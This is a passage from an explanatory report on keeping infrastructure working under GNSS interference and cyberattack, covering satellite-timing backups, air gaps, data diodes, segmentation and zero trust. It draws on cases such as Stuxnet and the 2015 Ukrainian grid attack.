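| 2021 | 28.1 | Not given |
| 2022 | 30.9 | 26 |
| 2023 | 39.9 | 342 |
| 2024 | 56.1 | 820 |
| 2025 | 57.1 (provisional) | 1,276 |

Signal losses rose by 43% between 2023 and 2025, with nearly all of the increase in the first year. Over the same period, airlines' reports of jamming rose by 67% and reports of spoofing by 193%, according to IATA (2026). Reports may have risen faster than losses partly because pilots became more likely to report interference. But a count of losses can also leave out spoofing, because a spoofed receiver still has a signal. IATA is still developing a way to measure spoofing from flight data.

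Latvia registered 379 cases from January to April 2026, 5% fewer than a year earlier. But Finland had 421 cases in the first two months of 2026, about 50% more per month than in 2025, when it had 1,704 in total, according to Mondo's *Mape postaju čista fikcija* (2026). India, far from the Baltic, counted 1,951 cases in the two years to November 2025, according to GPS World's *IATA sounds alarm over rising GNSS interference*.

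Worldwide totals for GPS interference depend heavily on what people count. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, recorded 36,253 interference events in the 21 months to September 2024, while a separate working group estimated 41,000 spoofed flights in a single month (EconoTimes, *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*). A tracking service quoted by Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, puts the number at about 900 affected flights a day, which is a little under 1% of all flights, based on the 2025 total of 38.7 million.

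Ryan (2026), in *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps*, reports that Congress's audit office found the US aviation regulator lacks continuous monitoring for jamming that affects aviation communications. The country may therefore not know how much of this jamming occurs.

Crews have mostly coped because they can still navigate with older equipment that relies on inertial sensors or ground transmitters, and can ask air traffic controllers for headings. But GPS also feeds other systems on board, including the clocks, the weather radar and the system that tells pilots to "pull up" when the ground is close. Pilots told Hunt of false warnings at safe heights, and one said that crews sometimes switch the alarm off. Ron Hay, who heads the international pilots' federation, fears that pilots will stop trusting the warnings. The effects can also outlast the interference. IATA found that many receivers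 took more than 30 minutes to recover.

Airports need the older equipment too, because a backup on the aircraft is of little use without matching equipment on the ground. In spring 2024 Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu, Estonia, for about a month because landings there relied on GPS. It resumed them once the airport had an approach that used ground transmitters.

The worst case was the crash of an Azerbaijan Airlines aircraft in Kazakhstan on 25 December 2024, which killed 38 people and is hard to blame on interference alone. Mondo reports that losing GPS while trying to land in fog kept the pilots from reaching their planned airport but was not the primary cause of the crash. Russia's president later acknowledged that Russian air-defence missiles had exploded near the aircraft.

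Shipping has had the problem at least as long. An investigation cited in Shen and colleagues' 2020 study found 9,883 spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian vessels since 2016. In June 2025, during fighting between Israel and Iran, the maritime data company Windward counted nearly 1,000 ships a day with disturbed positions in and around the Gulf. Two tankers, *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn*, collided off the United Arab Emirates that month. The Emirati authorities blamed a navigational misjudgement, and a crew can avoid another ship by radar and by sight, without GPS. But interference can corrupt the positions that ships broadcast to each other, which gives the crew more to check in a crowded strait.

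### Power grids and phone networks need the time

A control loop that doses chlorine can run for years with a clock that is a minute wrong, but some equipment needs its clock to match those of distant equipment to within microseconds. Power companies use phasor measurement units, which record where the alternating voltage is in its cycle. By comparing readings from units hundreds of kilometres apart, staff can see strain building up on the grid. On a 60-hertz grid, a timing error of 26 microseconds shifts the reading by a little over half a degree, which is enough on its own to reach the 1% limit on total error in the usual standard.

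A wrong reading alone doesn't stop the generators or lines, but it leaves staff with one fewer way to judge the grid's condition. The risk is greater if the company has connected these readings to automatic controls, because the equipment may then respond to a strain that doesn't exist.

Many mobile phone networks, including most 5G, alternate between sending and receiving on the same frequency. Neighbouring masts have to switch together, and engineers usually allow each one an error of up to 1.5 microseconds. Beyond that, one mast may transmit while its neighbour is receiving from a phone. A driverless taxi that can navigate without satellites could still lose contact with its dispatcher and remote assistance if the phone network no longer kept accurate time.

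A mistake can have the same effect as an attack. On 26 January 2016, while the US Air Force was retiring an old GPS satellite, some of the other GPS satellites broadcast a time correction that was wrong by about 13 microseconds. Telecoms equipment in several countries raised alarms for hours, although positions stayed accurate. The error was far above the limit for phone networks and about half the limit for the power grid.

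### How long a clock can run alone

A receiver that loses its signal falls back on a local clock. If that clock has a steady frequency error of 10⁻¹¹, it gains or loses one part in a hundred billion. A day has 86,400 seconds:

*86,400 seconds × 10⁻¹¹ = 0.864 microseconds a day*

A clock that starts out exactly right drifts past the 1.5-microsecond limit in 1.7 days and the 26-microsecond limit in 30 days. Australia's target of three months in isolation is much longer than either period.

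| Steady frequency error | Passes 1.5 µs after | Passes 26 µs after | Error after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 hours | 3 days | 778 µs |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 1.7 days | 30 days | 78 µs |
| 10⁻¹² | 17 days | 10 months | 7.8 µs |
| 10⁻¹³ | Nearly 6 months | 8 years | 0.8 µs |

To last 90 days without GNSS, a phone mast would need a clock steady to about 2 × 10⁻¹³, while a phasor unit could use one about 17 times less steady. This is harder in practice because a clock's frequency changes with age and temperature. A clock that starts with no error but whose frequency shifts by 10⁻¹¹ a month is 117 microseconds out after 90 days, which is worse than the steady clock in the table. Engineers can correct part of this error by comparing the clock with GNSS for some months beforehand and recording how its frequency changes.

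Clocks often only have to match one another, not the outside world as the calculation assumes. If a phone company sends time from one central clock to all its masts over its own cables, the whole network can drift by 78 microseconds together and the masts will still be synchronised with one another. Problems arise where its masts are close to those of a neighbouring network on the same or nearby frequencies. A grid operator has the same problem when it compares its readings with those of the grid next door. Companies that plan to isolate themselves for months should therefore agree beforehand whose clock they will follow.

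### Substitutes for the satellites

No single substitute provides everything that GNSS does. The prices below are rough, because they vary with the specification and the site.

| Substitute | Gives | Main weakness | Cost and state in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo's signed messages (OSNMA) | Position and time | Does not stop jamming | Free signal, in service since July 2025; needs a compatible receiver |
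| eLoran | Time, and position to tens of metres | Needs a chain of large transmitters | Tens of millions of pounds or more for a country; few in service |
| Rubidium clock | Time for days or weeks | Drifts | Thousands of dollars; widely used |
| Caesium clock | Time for weeks or months | Price and upkeep | Tens of thousands of dollars; used at central sites |
| Time by fibre | Time, continuously | Somebody can cut or misuse the cable | Moderate where fibre exists; in use at laboratories, banks and some networks |

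Galileo, the European system, attaches a cryptographic tag to its navigation messages and broadcasts the key to the tag a little later. A receiver stores the message, waits for the key and then uses it to check the tag. A forger would have to send a false message before the key was public, and so could not make a valid tag for it. The receiver needs its own roughly correct clock to tell an old key from a new one.

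The signature covers only the content of the message, so an attacker can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay, which changes the arrival times the receiver uses to calculate distance. Signing is still a cheap improvement because it defeats the simplest forgeries. The main obstacle is replacing or updating receivers. Jiménez and colleagues describe the use of OSNMA in communication between vehicles as still at a very early stage.

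The ground-based system eLoran transmits at high power from tall masts, at around 100 kilohertz, a much lower frequency than GPS. Its signal can be a million times stronger than a satellite's when it reaches the receiver, and it can be received indoors. An attacker would need a large antenna to jam it over a wide area. With local corrections, eLoran can keep time to well within a microsecond, but its position is accurate only to 10 or 20 metres at best, which is good enough for a ship entering harbour but not for keeping a car in its lane.

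Governments have been slow to fund eLoran. The United States closed its predecessor in 2010, and Britain's network stopped offering navigation at the end of 2015 after its European partners switched off their transmitters. In 2025, Britain set aside £71 million for a new eLoran programme. China and South Korea have continued to build eLoran systems. Like GNSS, eLoran is a radio signal that crosses an air gap. But if a receiver uses both, an attacker would have to overpower two very different systems at once, and the receiver can compare them and raise an alarm when they differ.

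Better clocks are the only substitute that works without outside input. A caesium clock with a fractional error of 5 × 10⁻¹³ would be off by less than 4 microseconds after 90 days, which is well within what a power grid can tolerate but too much for a phone mast. Few companies would install a caesium clock at every mast, but a company could install a few at central sites and distribute the time from there.

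That distribution usually runs over fibre. Britain's National Physical Laboratory already sends time by fibre to financial firms in London, and equipment developed at the physics laboratory CERN can keep distant clocks within a nanosecond of each other. Such systems send messages in both directions to correct for the delay in the cable. This complicates air-gapping a plant, because the fibre that brings the time is also a network connection.

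Timing limits measured in microseconds, though, don't require traffic in both directions. Light takes about 490 microseconds to travel 100 kilometres of fibre, and temperature changes alter that by well under a microsecond, so engineers can measure the delay once and then send a bare timing pulse one way along a dedicated fibre. They would have to measure the delay again whenever the cable was rerouted, and the plant would still need a good local clock in case the cable was cut.

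## Air gaps and their record

Strictly defined, an air gap rules out every network connection, including wireless ones, so a plant whose control room shares a printer with the accounts office doesn't have one. ESET (2021), a security company that reviewed attacks on such networks, uses a similarly strict definition. Zetter (2025) uses a looser one in *Fully Operational*, her testimony to a US congressional hearing, where she calls the control systems at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, air-gapped because they were "not directly connected to the internet".

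A control network can meet the looser definition and still have a cable to an office network that is on the internet. An attacker then needs two steps to reach it instead of one. Some operators call a network air-gapped when it shares switches with the office network and only a software setting separates their traffic. The Australian Signals Directorate considers such settings "minimally effective" and accepts them only as a stopgap.

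A strict air gap at the waterworks would block a supplier's cloud model and any AI trying to break in over the internet, but that protection would end if someone plugged a laptop with a mobile connection into the isolated network.

### Separation and isolation

In its *CI Fortify* advice of July 2026, the Directorate says operators should be able to disconnect their vital systems from everything else in a crisis and still deliver the service. This is more flexible than a permanent air gap. The Directorate calls this ability isolation and distinguishes it from physical separation, in which vital systems share no switches, routers or computers with other networks.

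A waterworks might have its own switches and computers, connected to head office by one cable that an engineer can unplug in a second. But if the server that checks staff passwords is at head office, staff may be unable to log in once the cable is unplugged. The works is then disconnected but not isolated, because it still depends on that server. The Directorate therefore wants operators to duplicate shared services inside the control network. The right-hand column below gives an invented example for each.

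| Shared service | What it does | What could go wrong at a disconnected waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Checks passwords and permissions | Operators can't log in after a restart |
| Name and address services | Let computers find one another | Control-room screens can't find the server with the pump readings |
| Certificates | Prove that a device is genuine | Devices reject one another once their certificates expire |
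| Shared computers and storage | Run several servers on one machine and hold their data | The supervisory system stops because it was running at head office |
| Backup | Keeps spare copies | Engineers can't restore a server that fails |
| Document store | Holds settings and controller software | Engineers can't find the program for a replacement PLC |
| Time | Keeps clocks in step | Alarms appear in the wrong order |

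An intruder in the office network could also switch off backup generators if they take commands from there. Operators also depend on repair firms, fuel and water-treatment chemicals, which many of them will want at once in a national crisis. The Directorate recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems together, since a test of one system may miss its dependence on another. Staff then have to keep checking that nobody has reconnected anything.

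The Directorate acknowledges that isolated systems miss security patches, that outside specialists see less of what is happening in them, and that staff depend more on USB drives and other removable media, which may be infected. These risks make one another worse. Operators often scan each drive on a separate computer before it enters the plant, but that computer may also stop receiving updates and so fail to recognise new malicious software.

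The Directorate also concedes that complete physical isolation may not be feasible for organisations with scattered sites or services that depend on the internet. The online edition from CISA and ASD's ACSC sets different priorities for each kind of infrastructure. An industrial plant should separate and isolate its vital systems. A scattered network should use its own fibres where it can, and encrypt whatever has to travel over a telecoms company's lines. An online service should strengthen its boundary and protect its administrator accounts. A waterworks mostly fits the industrial description, except for its distant pumping stations. A robotaxi fleet is both scattered and online.

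### The case for disconnection

In *A Rubicon*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, the computer security specialist Geer gives a more general argument for keeping some infrastructure disconnected. He argues that risk comes from dependence, and that dependence passes along a chain. A hospital that never uses the internet still depends on it if its electricity supplier does. Nobody can trace all these chains, so people underestimate the total risk and protect against too little of it.

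Engineers usually guard against failure by installing a spare. If each of two pump controllers has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking down on a given day, and the breakdowns are unrelated, both will break down on only 1 day in 10,000. This calculation doesn't hold for a deliberate attack, because if both controllers run the same software, an attacker who finds a flaw in one can stop both. Geer thinks spares make matters worse in this case because they put the flaw in more places.

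Protection against an attacker comes from a different mechanism that does the same job, such as a valve that a person can turn. Geer compares this to a firebreak, a strip of cleared land that a forest fire can't cross. Manual and analogue equipment seldom shares a weakness with software or with other manual equipment. Much of it already exists and is paid for, and rebuilding it after a country has scrapped it would cost too much. Geer wants people to use it continuously so that the equipment keeps working and they keep their skills.

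Geer also applies the argument to machine learning. He says people should not trust a trained model unless they can examine why it made a decision, and should insist on this before they depend on the model, because reversing that dependence later may be too expensive. One of his examples is a proposal to allow only self-driving cars on the motorway between Seattle and Tacoma. He doubts that automation helps drivers when it matters, because it reduces their work when there is little to do and adds to it when there is a lot.

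He praised the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, a US Senate bill that Angus King of Maine had introduced in 2017, as "precisely the kind of step that must be taken". Congress passed a version in December 2019 as part of the annual defence act. It set up a two-year pilot programme in which the Department of Energy's national laboratories would work with volunteer energy companies. They were to look for new kinds of weakness and test ways of isolating the most critical controls, including the use of analogue and non-digital devices.

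The best-known result is a national strategy for "cyber-informed engineering", which the department published in June 2022. It encourages engineers to design equipment so that an intruder who controls the software still can't cause the worst damage. A mechanical relief valve, for example, opens at a set pressure whatever the computer commands. Such design is a useful part of what Geer wanted, but a plant can have the valve and remain fully connected. The Act did not require any company to disconnect a system or keep a manual one.

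The main reply to Geer is that economic pressure leads operators to reconnect isolated systems. Zetter recalls that a presidential commission warned in 1997 against connecting oil, gas and electricity controls to the internet. Companies kept connecting them, for reasons ranging from convenience to regulators' requirements. Robert Lee, who testified alongside Zetter and runs the industrial security company Dragos, said operators feel enormous pressure to buy the cheapest equipment even when they doubt its security.

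Geer largely agrees about the pressure. He writes that no balance sheet will justify keeping human skills, and that the exits "will not" stay open without action. The disagreement is about whether governments would compel or pay companies to keep them open for decades. The Act is discouraging, since it produced research and advice but no lasting duty. Geer also understates the cost of the old equipment. Even if a hand-operated valve was paid for long ago, somebody still has to grease it and pay people to practise turning it.

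### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the best-known program to have crossed an air gap, sabotaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Natanz. According to Zetter, it probably first infected systems there in late 2007, and nobody discovered it until 2010. The attackers needed an insider to carry the code in. Once inside, it looked for a particular model of Siemens PLC connected to particular equipment, and did nothing harmful elsewhere.

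An early version of Stuxnet recorded 30 days of normal readings, then closed the exit valves on some centrifuges so that gas built up inside. It kept the valves closed for two hours, or until the pressure reached five times its normal level. Meanwhile it sent the recorded readings to the engineers' screens and disabled the safety system that should have shut the centrifuges down.

A later version of Stuxnet raised the frequency that drove the centrifuges from 1,064 to 1,400 hertz for 15 minutes, and 13 days later cut it to 2 hertz for 50 minutes. The high speed strained the machines, and the low speed let the separated uranium mix again. When engineers inspected the PLC's program, Stuxnet showed them a clean copy. Tatyana Bolton, who represents an association of industrial security companies, told the same hearing that Stuxnet destroyed nearly 1,000 centrifuges.

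The air gap made the attack harder only by forcing the attackers to recruit an insider. They would have needed most of their other preparation anyway, including a set of test centrifuges, because the equipment was unusual. An ordinary waterworks uses common PLCs and pumps, so an attacker who got across its air gap would have less to learn.

Stuxnet also worked without instructions from outside. An air gap prevents an intruder on the internet from watching the plant and adapting the attack, but a program that already contains all its instructions doesn't need a connection. The gap didn't help the engineers notice the sabotage either. Lee said in 2025 that most operators of critical infrastructure would still be unable to detect Stuxnet or its techniques. His company sells the monitoring they lack, but the sabotage at Natanz went undetected for three years, which supports his point.

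### USB drives, suppliers and insiders

By 2021, ESET had counted 17 malware frameworks, or sets of malicious programs, built to get information across air gaps. All of them used USB drives and attacked Windows computers. Most first infected an internet-connected office computer, often by email, and waited for someone to plug in a drive. The drive then carried the malicious code to the isolated network and brought stolen files back. In rarer cases, the attack used no internet-connected computer, and the attackers apparently had a person on site.

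About half the frameworks could only send information out, so the attackers could not send new commands to the programs inside. More than three-quarters used malicious shortcut files or automatic start-up files on the drive. Microsoft had patched more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcuts over the previous decade. An isolated computer that misses these patches therefore remains vulnerable to the method attackers have used most.

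ESET also found that all 17 frameworks were designed for spying, though at least one could sabotage equipment too. This is partly because ESET counted only malware that could pass information back to the attacker, which leaves out a program that crosses the gap once and breaks something. The total is probably too low as well, because isolated computers don't send reports to security companies. Four of the frameworks came to light in the first half of 2020, which SecurityWeek takes as proof of growing interest, but researchers may have become better at finding them.

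ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group with air gap capable tools targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a group that deployed two separate toolsets against air-gapped systems within five years. ESET detected the tools at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in 2019 and 2021, and at a European governmental organisation between May 2022 and March 2024. These cases show that a capable group can cross an air gap. They are weaker evidence of how often anyone would try at a plant, because few waterworks hold secrets worth this much effort, as governments do.

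An insider may be working for the attacker, as at Natanz, or may mean no harm. In a conference talk on air gaps, Guri (2018) described an infected USB drive left in the car park of a US military base in the Middle East. Someone at the base plugged it into a laptop on a military network, and a worm called Agent.BTZ spread to classified and unclassified networks. The Pentagon took nearly a year to remove it.

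Suppliers are harder to exclude than strangers' USB drives because a plant needs their software. The security firms Symantec and Kaspersky traced later versions of Stuxnet to infections at five Iranian companies, some of which supplied industrial control equipment. In 2013 and 2014, a group known as Dragonfly hid malicious code in software that customers would download from the websites of several equipment makers. Even at a plant with a perfect air gap, an engineer could have approved that software and carried it in on a clean drive. An engineer could in the same way bring in a software update containing a trained model that the plant hadn't requested.

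Alexis Dorais-Joncas, a researcher at ESET, considers air gaps worthwhile but doesn't think they fix the problems of outdated systems or careless staff. That seems fair on this record, though the record is far from complete. Nobody publishes a count of the attacks that air gaps stopped, so researchers can count only the gaps that attackers crossed.

### Gaps that did not exist

In May 2011 Seán McGurk, who directed the US government's centre for responding to cyber incidents, told Congress that in hundreds of inspections of privately owned infrastructure, his department had never found a control network separated from the company's business network. Inspectors found an average of 11 direct connections between the two networks, and as many as 250 in extreme cases, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Cybersecurity* (2011).

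If even 1% of plants had been completely separated, 300 inspections of randomly chosen plants would have had only about a 1 in 20 chance of finding none. Companies volunteered for these inspections, and some had already suffered an intrusion, so the sample was not random. The inspections are also 15 years old. Even so, complete separation must have been rare among American companies at the time.

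Many of the connections had ordinary causes. McGurk later told FedScoop that some were as innocuous as a printer that the business and control networks shared "to save time and money". A printer is a small computer, and if it is cabled to both networks, an intruder may be able to go through it from one to the other. An operator may not think of it as a connection.

Other systems could be reached from the public internet. In 2013, Zetter reported that a researcher's automated scan of the internet had found 30,000 computers that accepted remote control without a password. They included systems at two hydroelectric plants in New York and the ventilation controls for a mine in Romania. A larger study, Project SHINE, found more than 2 million exposed devices related to industrial control, according to FedScoop. These counts show that owners can leave a connection open without noticing or caring,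 though not how many owners believed they had an air gap.

McGurk's findings suggest that the most common failure is that the air gap never existed. This is also the easiest failure to fix, because engineers can trace cables and remove a printer without having to stop a skilled foreign attacker. They have to repeat the search, though, because staff may later connect another device to save time and money.

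### Signals by heat, sound and light

Mordechai Guri's team at Ben-Gurion University in Israel has found stranger ways across an air gap, sending data from disconnected computers by heat, fan noise and flashing lights. Each method needs software on the disconnected computer to produce the signal, for instance by working the processor hard to send a 1 and letting it cool to send a 0. Guri therefore assumes that the attacker already has a foothold inside the network.

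An uninfected computer's heat doesn't encode data such as passwords, and an attacker can't send it commands by warming it, because no program on it reads temperature changes as messages. Screens and cables are a partial exception because they give off faint radio signals that an eavesdropper can sometimes read without infecting anything. These signals can reveal what is on the screen, but the eavesdropper can't use them to send commands. A satellite antenna is different because it is designed to receive signals from outside.

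In the team's published experiments, heat carried about 8 bits an hour between neighbouring computers, fan noise about 900 bits an hour, and a hard-drive light about 4,000 bits a second. At those rates, a 32-character password of 256 bits would take 32 hours to send by heat, 17 minutes by fan noise and less than a tenth of a second by light.

ESET knew of alleged attacks that used such signals but of none that had been publicly confirmed, and it advises defenders to deal with USB drives first. This advice applies even more strongly to infrastructure, because these signals mainly help a spy get secrets out. An attacker who wants to stop a pump and has already infected its controls does not need to send anything back.

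### What a transport network could air-gap

A railway interlocking, the equipment that prevents a signaller from sending two trains onto conflicting routes, is among the best candidates for isolation. Early interlockings were frames of levers and metal bars, and many railways still use electrical relays, so the function needs neither AI nor an outside network. But a strict air gap around a single interlocking would be awkward, because its signaller has to know which trains are coming from the next interlocking.

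The railway can solve this by putting the gap around a whole line. It owns the land beside the track and can lay cables there that no other network uses, much as the Australian Signals Directorate recommends for scattered systems. The signals then reach the driver as coloured lights. The railway would lose automatic updates from its planning computers, and would need staff or a one-way link to keep passengers' screens current. Technicians' laptops would remain a way in. Lines that radio permission to proceed to the driver's cab can't have an air gap at all. Even on a line with an air gap, a forged radio-stop like those in Poland could still halt trains.

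A traffic signal that runs on a timetable can also work without a network, as long as its clock agrees with those at neighbouring junctions. A quartz clock that is off by ten parts in a million gains or loses nearly a second a day, so after a fortnight the signals along a road might be noticeably out of step. Many American controllers avoid this by counting the cycles of the mains supply, which are the same for every junction on the grid. Without a network, a technician would have to visit each junction to change its timetable, which is tolerable for a small town but expensive for a large city.

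A robotaxi depot is hard to isolate completely. Its gates, lighting and power equipment could run on an air-gapped network, with staff directing cars to their bays by hand. But the cars have been on mobile phone networks all day, and many fast chargers exchange data with the vehicle, so plugging in a car is a little like plugging in a USB drive from outside. The depot could use simpler chargers, which pass little more than electricity and a basic signal to set the current, but charging would take longer and the company might need more cars.

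A taxi fleet can't be air-gapped while it is in service, because bookings and remote assistance reach the cars by radio. The taxi company can still keep the servers that command the cars on separate equipment from its office computers, so that a stolen email password doesn't give an attacker access to the whole fleet. It can also follow the Directorate's advice to treat the phone company's network as hostile and encrypt everything that crosses it. Encryption stops someone on that network from forging an order to the cars, but not someone who has taken over the taxi company's server, because that server holds the keys.

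## Segmentation and one-way links

Most operators keep some outside connections, because head office wants production figures and suppliers carry out repairs remotely. Segmentation divides a network into zones and controls the traffic between them, so that an intruder who takes over an office computer can't automatically reach the pumps. It keeps AI out less completely than an air gap does, because any permitted connection can carry an AI system's output as easily as a person's. But it allows an operator to let an AI tool read the plant's data without letting it send commands.

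### Zones, conduits and the buffer zone

IEC 62443, the main international standard for industrial security, groups equipment with similar security needs into zones connected by controlled paths called conduits. Zones sort equipment by risk, unlike the Purdue model, which sorts it by function. A waterworks could put its chlorine dosing in one zone and its car-park lighting in another, even though a PLC runs each. The standard grades the protection a zone needs from level 1, against accidental misuse, to level 4, against a well-funded attacker with specialist skills. Engineers then list the traffic each conduit must carry and block the rest.

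A conduit can be very narrow. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in 2026 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) with agencies from six other countries, gives the example of a sensor that may communicate only with its own controller. A firewall that can interpret industrial protocols can also allow requests to read a value while blocking requests to change it. This is useful when an AI tool has access, because the network enforces the read-only limit, so the limit doesn't depend on the tool's own settings, which a supplier's update could change. The NCSC wants monitoring, analytics and business systems to have no direct control over plant equipment.

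This kind of inspection requires the firewall to decrypt encrypted traffic, so an intruder who takes over the firewall can read that traffic. Engineers also can't write rules for paths they don't know about, and NCSC warns that an unsecured radio link may not appear on the network diagram.

Operators usually put a buffer zone, called a demilitarised zone or DMZ, between the office and plant networks. Computers on either side may connect to machines in the buffer zone but never directly to computers on the other side.

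### One reading out, one command in

After the PLC has used a chlorine reading, the supervisory system stores it in the historian, the plant's archive of past measurements. NCSC recommends copying the archive over a one-way link to a second historian in the buffer zone. An engineer or maintenance model at head office logs in to the copy to get the reading, so the request never enters the plant. An intruder who took over the copy could show head office false readings but couldn't use the copy to change the dose. Staff might still change the dose because of a false reading, so they should phone the plant to check any odd figure.

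A supplier's technician who has to change the PLC's program needs a path in the other direction. The works switches on the supplier's access, which is normally off. The technician connects to a gateway in the buffer zone and proves their identity with more than a password. The gateway relays the session to that one PLC, and the firewall blocks every other destination. NCSC wants the plant's own equipment to open the connection to the gateway, so that the plant has no port open to incoming connections. When the job is done, the works switches the access off.

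Walid Dimachkie of Appgate, which sells access-control software, told a conference in December 2026 that US agencies should assume contractors' computers are already compromised, MeriTalk reported. He wants the gateway to record each session, enter the password without showing it to the contractor, and let staff end the session immediately.

These measures would also help when a contractor's laptop runs an AI agent, provided the agent works through the gateway. Staff could see its commands and cut it off, but they would have to recognise a harmful command before the PLC carried it out, and an agent can issue commands faster than anyone can read them. Requiring a person to approve each change would solve this, though it would slow repairs.

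### What a diode can and cannot carry

A data diode is usually an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a detector at the other. The receiving side has no light source, so it can't send anything back, even if someone misconfigures the software. A firewall can also enforce one-way traffic, but a mistaken setting or an intruder could let traffic flow the other way.

Most network software needs replies. Before a computer sends a file, it exchanges a handshake with the receiver, and it resends whatever the receiver reports missing. A diode blocks these replies, so engineers put a computer on each side. The computer inside the plant sends the local software the replies it needs and passes the data across the diode as a stream that requires none. The computer outside turns the stream back into files or readings. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly installed diode can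 harm operations by dropping handshakes.

The sender cannot detect which messages were lost, so it has to send spare copies. Suppose the link loses one message in 10,000 and the works sends a reading every second. The link then loses eight or nine readings a day. If the works sends each reading twice, and the losses are unrelated, both copies of a reading are lost about once every three years. Real losses often come in bursts, so the second copy should follow after a delay.

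An outward diode can't carry a command, an update or a reply into the plant. Forecasting and maintenance tools can still work, because a person can act on their results. Remote repairs are impossible, though, and somebody has to bring in each software update another way, probably on a USB drive. A diode doesn't block USB drives, which have most often carried malicious software across air gaps.

An operator can also install a diode facing inward, which lets updates in and keeps secrets from leaving. This would protect an embassy better than a waterworks, because malware built for sabotage, such as Stuxnet, can do damage without sending any data out. NCSC suggests using an inward diode to feed logs into an isolated security-monitoring system. It warns against installing one diode in each direction with ordinary software processing the incoming data, because that recreates a two-way connection.

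When a plant needs two-way traffic, NCSC prefers a cross-domain solution, a gateway in which hardware checks the structure of each message before any software inside reads it. At the waterworks, the gateway might accept only a new chlorine target, written as a number between two limits, and discard program files, longer messages and numbers outside the limits. It couldn't check whether a permitted number was sensible that day, but an AI system that sent its recommendations through the gateway could do only as much damage as the limits allowed.

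A robotaxi company could use the same idea. The cars' requests for remote help need answers, so a diode wouldn't work there. But the answers are often simple, such as "yes", "no" or a suggested path, and a gateway could reject anything else. The gateway could also block orders to stop more than a few cars a minute unless a second person approves. The company would have to decide how staff could override that limit in an emergency, when stopping the whole fleet may be right.

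### Which barriers are strongest

The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* doesn't number the barriers, but its wording implies an order. The position of diodes in the table is an inference, because the Directorate compares them only with ordinary gateways.

| Barrier | What keeps the networks apart | What can defeat it | The Directorate's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical isolation | No connection and no shared equipment | A USB drive, a laptop or a new cable | "Most effective" |
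| Separate equipment with a link that staff can cut | The link, which staff disconnect in a crisis | An attack before they disconnect it | Highly effective at stopping an intruder from spreading |
| Diode or cross-domain gateway | Hardware that limits direction or content | Poor design or upkeep | High assurance, better than an ordinary gateway |
| Encryption over a shared line | Keys held only by the operator's own devices | Stolen keys or a flaw in the encrypting device | Effective where the operator can't use its own cables |
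| Virtual networks and access lists | Settings in shared equipment | A mistaken or altered setting | "Minimally effective", acceptable for a time |

Encryption protects the messages on a telecoms company's line but doesn't keep the line working. The Directorate wants operators to plan for losing the line. It also tells them to encrypt with a separate device and never to rely on the encryption built into OT equipment.

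In a virtual network, one switch serves several networks and labels each message with the network it belongs to. The chlorine PLC and a printer in accounts can't exchange messages, even though they may be plugged into the same switch. But anyone who can change the switch's settings can connect the two. The Directorate therefore wants staff to manage such switches only from a separate, trusted network. Large companies often manage all their network settings from one central program, which saves work but gives an intruder a single place to undo the separation.

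Virtual networks remain common because they cost almost nothing on switches the operator already owns. A plant that can't afford new cables this year is still better off with a virtual network than with no segmentation.

Segmentation also gives an operator more choice in a crisis. According to NCSC, a plant with an undivided network can only cut off everything, while a segmented plant can close one supplier's access and keep the others. With a diode, it can keep sending readings out after closing every other link. The Directorate's fictional electricity company disconnects in five steps, starting with remote workers and ending with complete isolation.

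### Zero trust in old equipment

Zones protect a plant poorly if systems inside a zone accept each other's requests without checking them. Zero trust is the security principle that no user or device should be trusted merely because of its place in the network, so each request must be checked as if an intruder were already inside.

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), published in April with the FBI and the Departments of War, Energy and State, applies this principle to plants. CISA calls segmentation one of the most effective controls but "not foolproof", because people bridge air gaps, misconfigure virtual networks and write overly permissive access rules. It tells operators not to buy equipment whose security depends entirely on an air gap or a segmented network.

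CISA also says that applying office-style zero trust to OT wholesale is "neither reasonable nor feasible". Many controllers are decades old and can't check who sent a command. They keep few records, and even a routine security scan may knock one offline. Operators therefore have to put the checks in a gateway or firewall in front of the controller. An intruder who gets past that device can still send the controller commands, and it will carry them out.

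Emergency access creates another conflict. CISA calls it "non-negotiable", since an operator who has forgotten a password must still be able to stop a pump. But an account that bypasses the checks is also useful to an intruder. CISA recommends strict auditing and short lifespans for such accounts, and NCSC wants every attempt to use one to set off the most serious alarm. That seems a reasonable compromise if someone is awake to hear the alarm, but a small water utility can't guarantee that overnight.

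Automatic security responses are riskier in a plant than in an office. Dimachkie warned against letting security software fix problems by itself, because it might interrupt a military base's supply of clean water. Another speaker at the conference suggested running gateways in monitoring-only mode at first and tightening the rules gradually. He also recommended registering contractors locally, since an identity check that depends on a distant server fails when the plant disconnects.

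The US National Security Agency followed in October 2026 with its own guidance, *Hardening DoW Critical OT Environments With ZT Principles*, which mainly concerns military and other national security systems. According to ExecutiveGov, the agency warns that attackers use AI to automate reconnaissance and write attack code faster, and that operators create new openings when they add AI to their own plants. Zero trust can help with AI that has access, because the operator can give each tool its own account with narrow permissions. It does little about embedded AI, which sits inside equipment that has already passed the checks.

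### Boundaries that failed and boundaries that held

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. They had entered the companies' office networks months earlier through infected email attachments and collected staff passwords. They then logged in to the control networks through the companies' remote-access connections, which required only a password, and opened breakers at around 30 substations.

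The attackers also corrupted the devices that passed commands to the substations, so operators couldn't close the breakers again remotely. Crews drove out and closed them by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The boundary failed because anyone with a staff password could connect remotely. Requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from a separate device, would have made the stolen passwords much less useful.

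Malicious software known as Triton, found at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, had reached the plant's safety controllers. These are separate from the ordinary controls and shut the process down when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. The attackers reportedly crossed from the office network through a badly configured firewall and took over a computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers.

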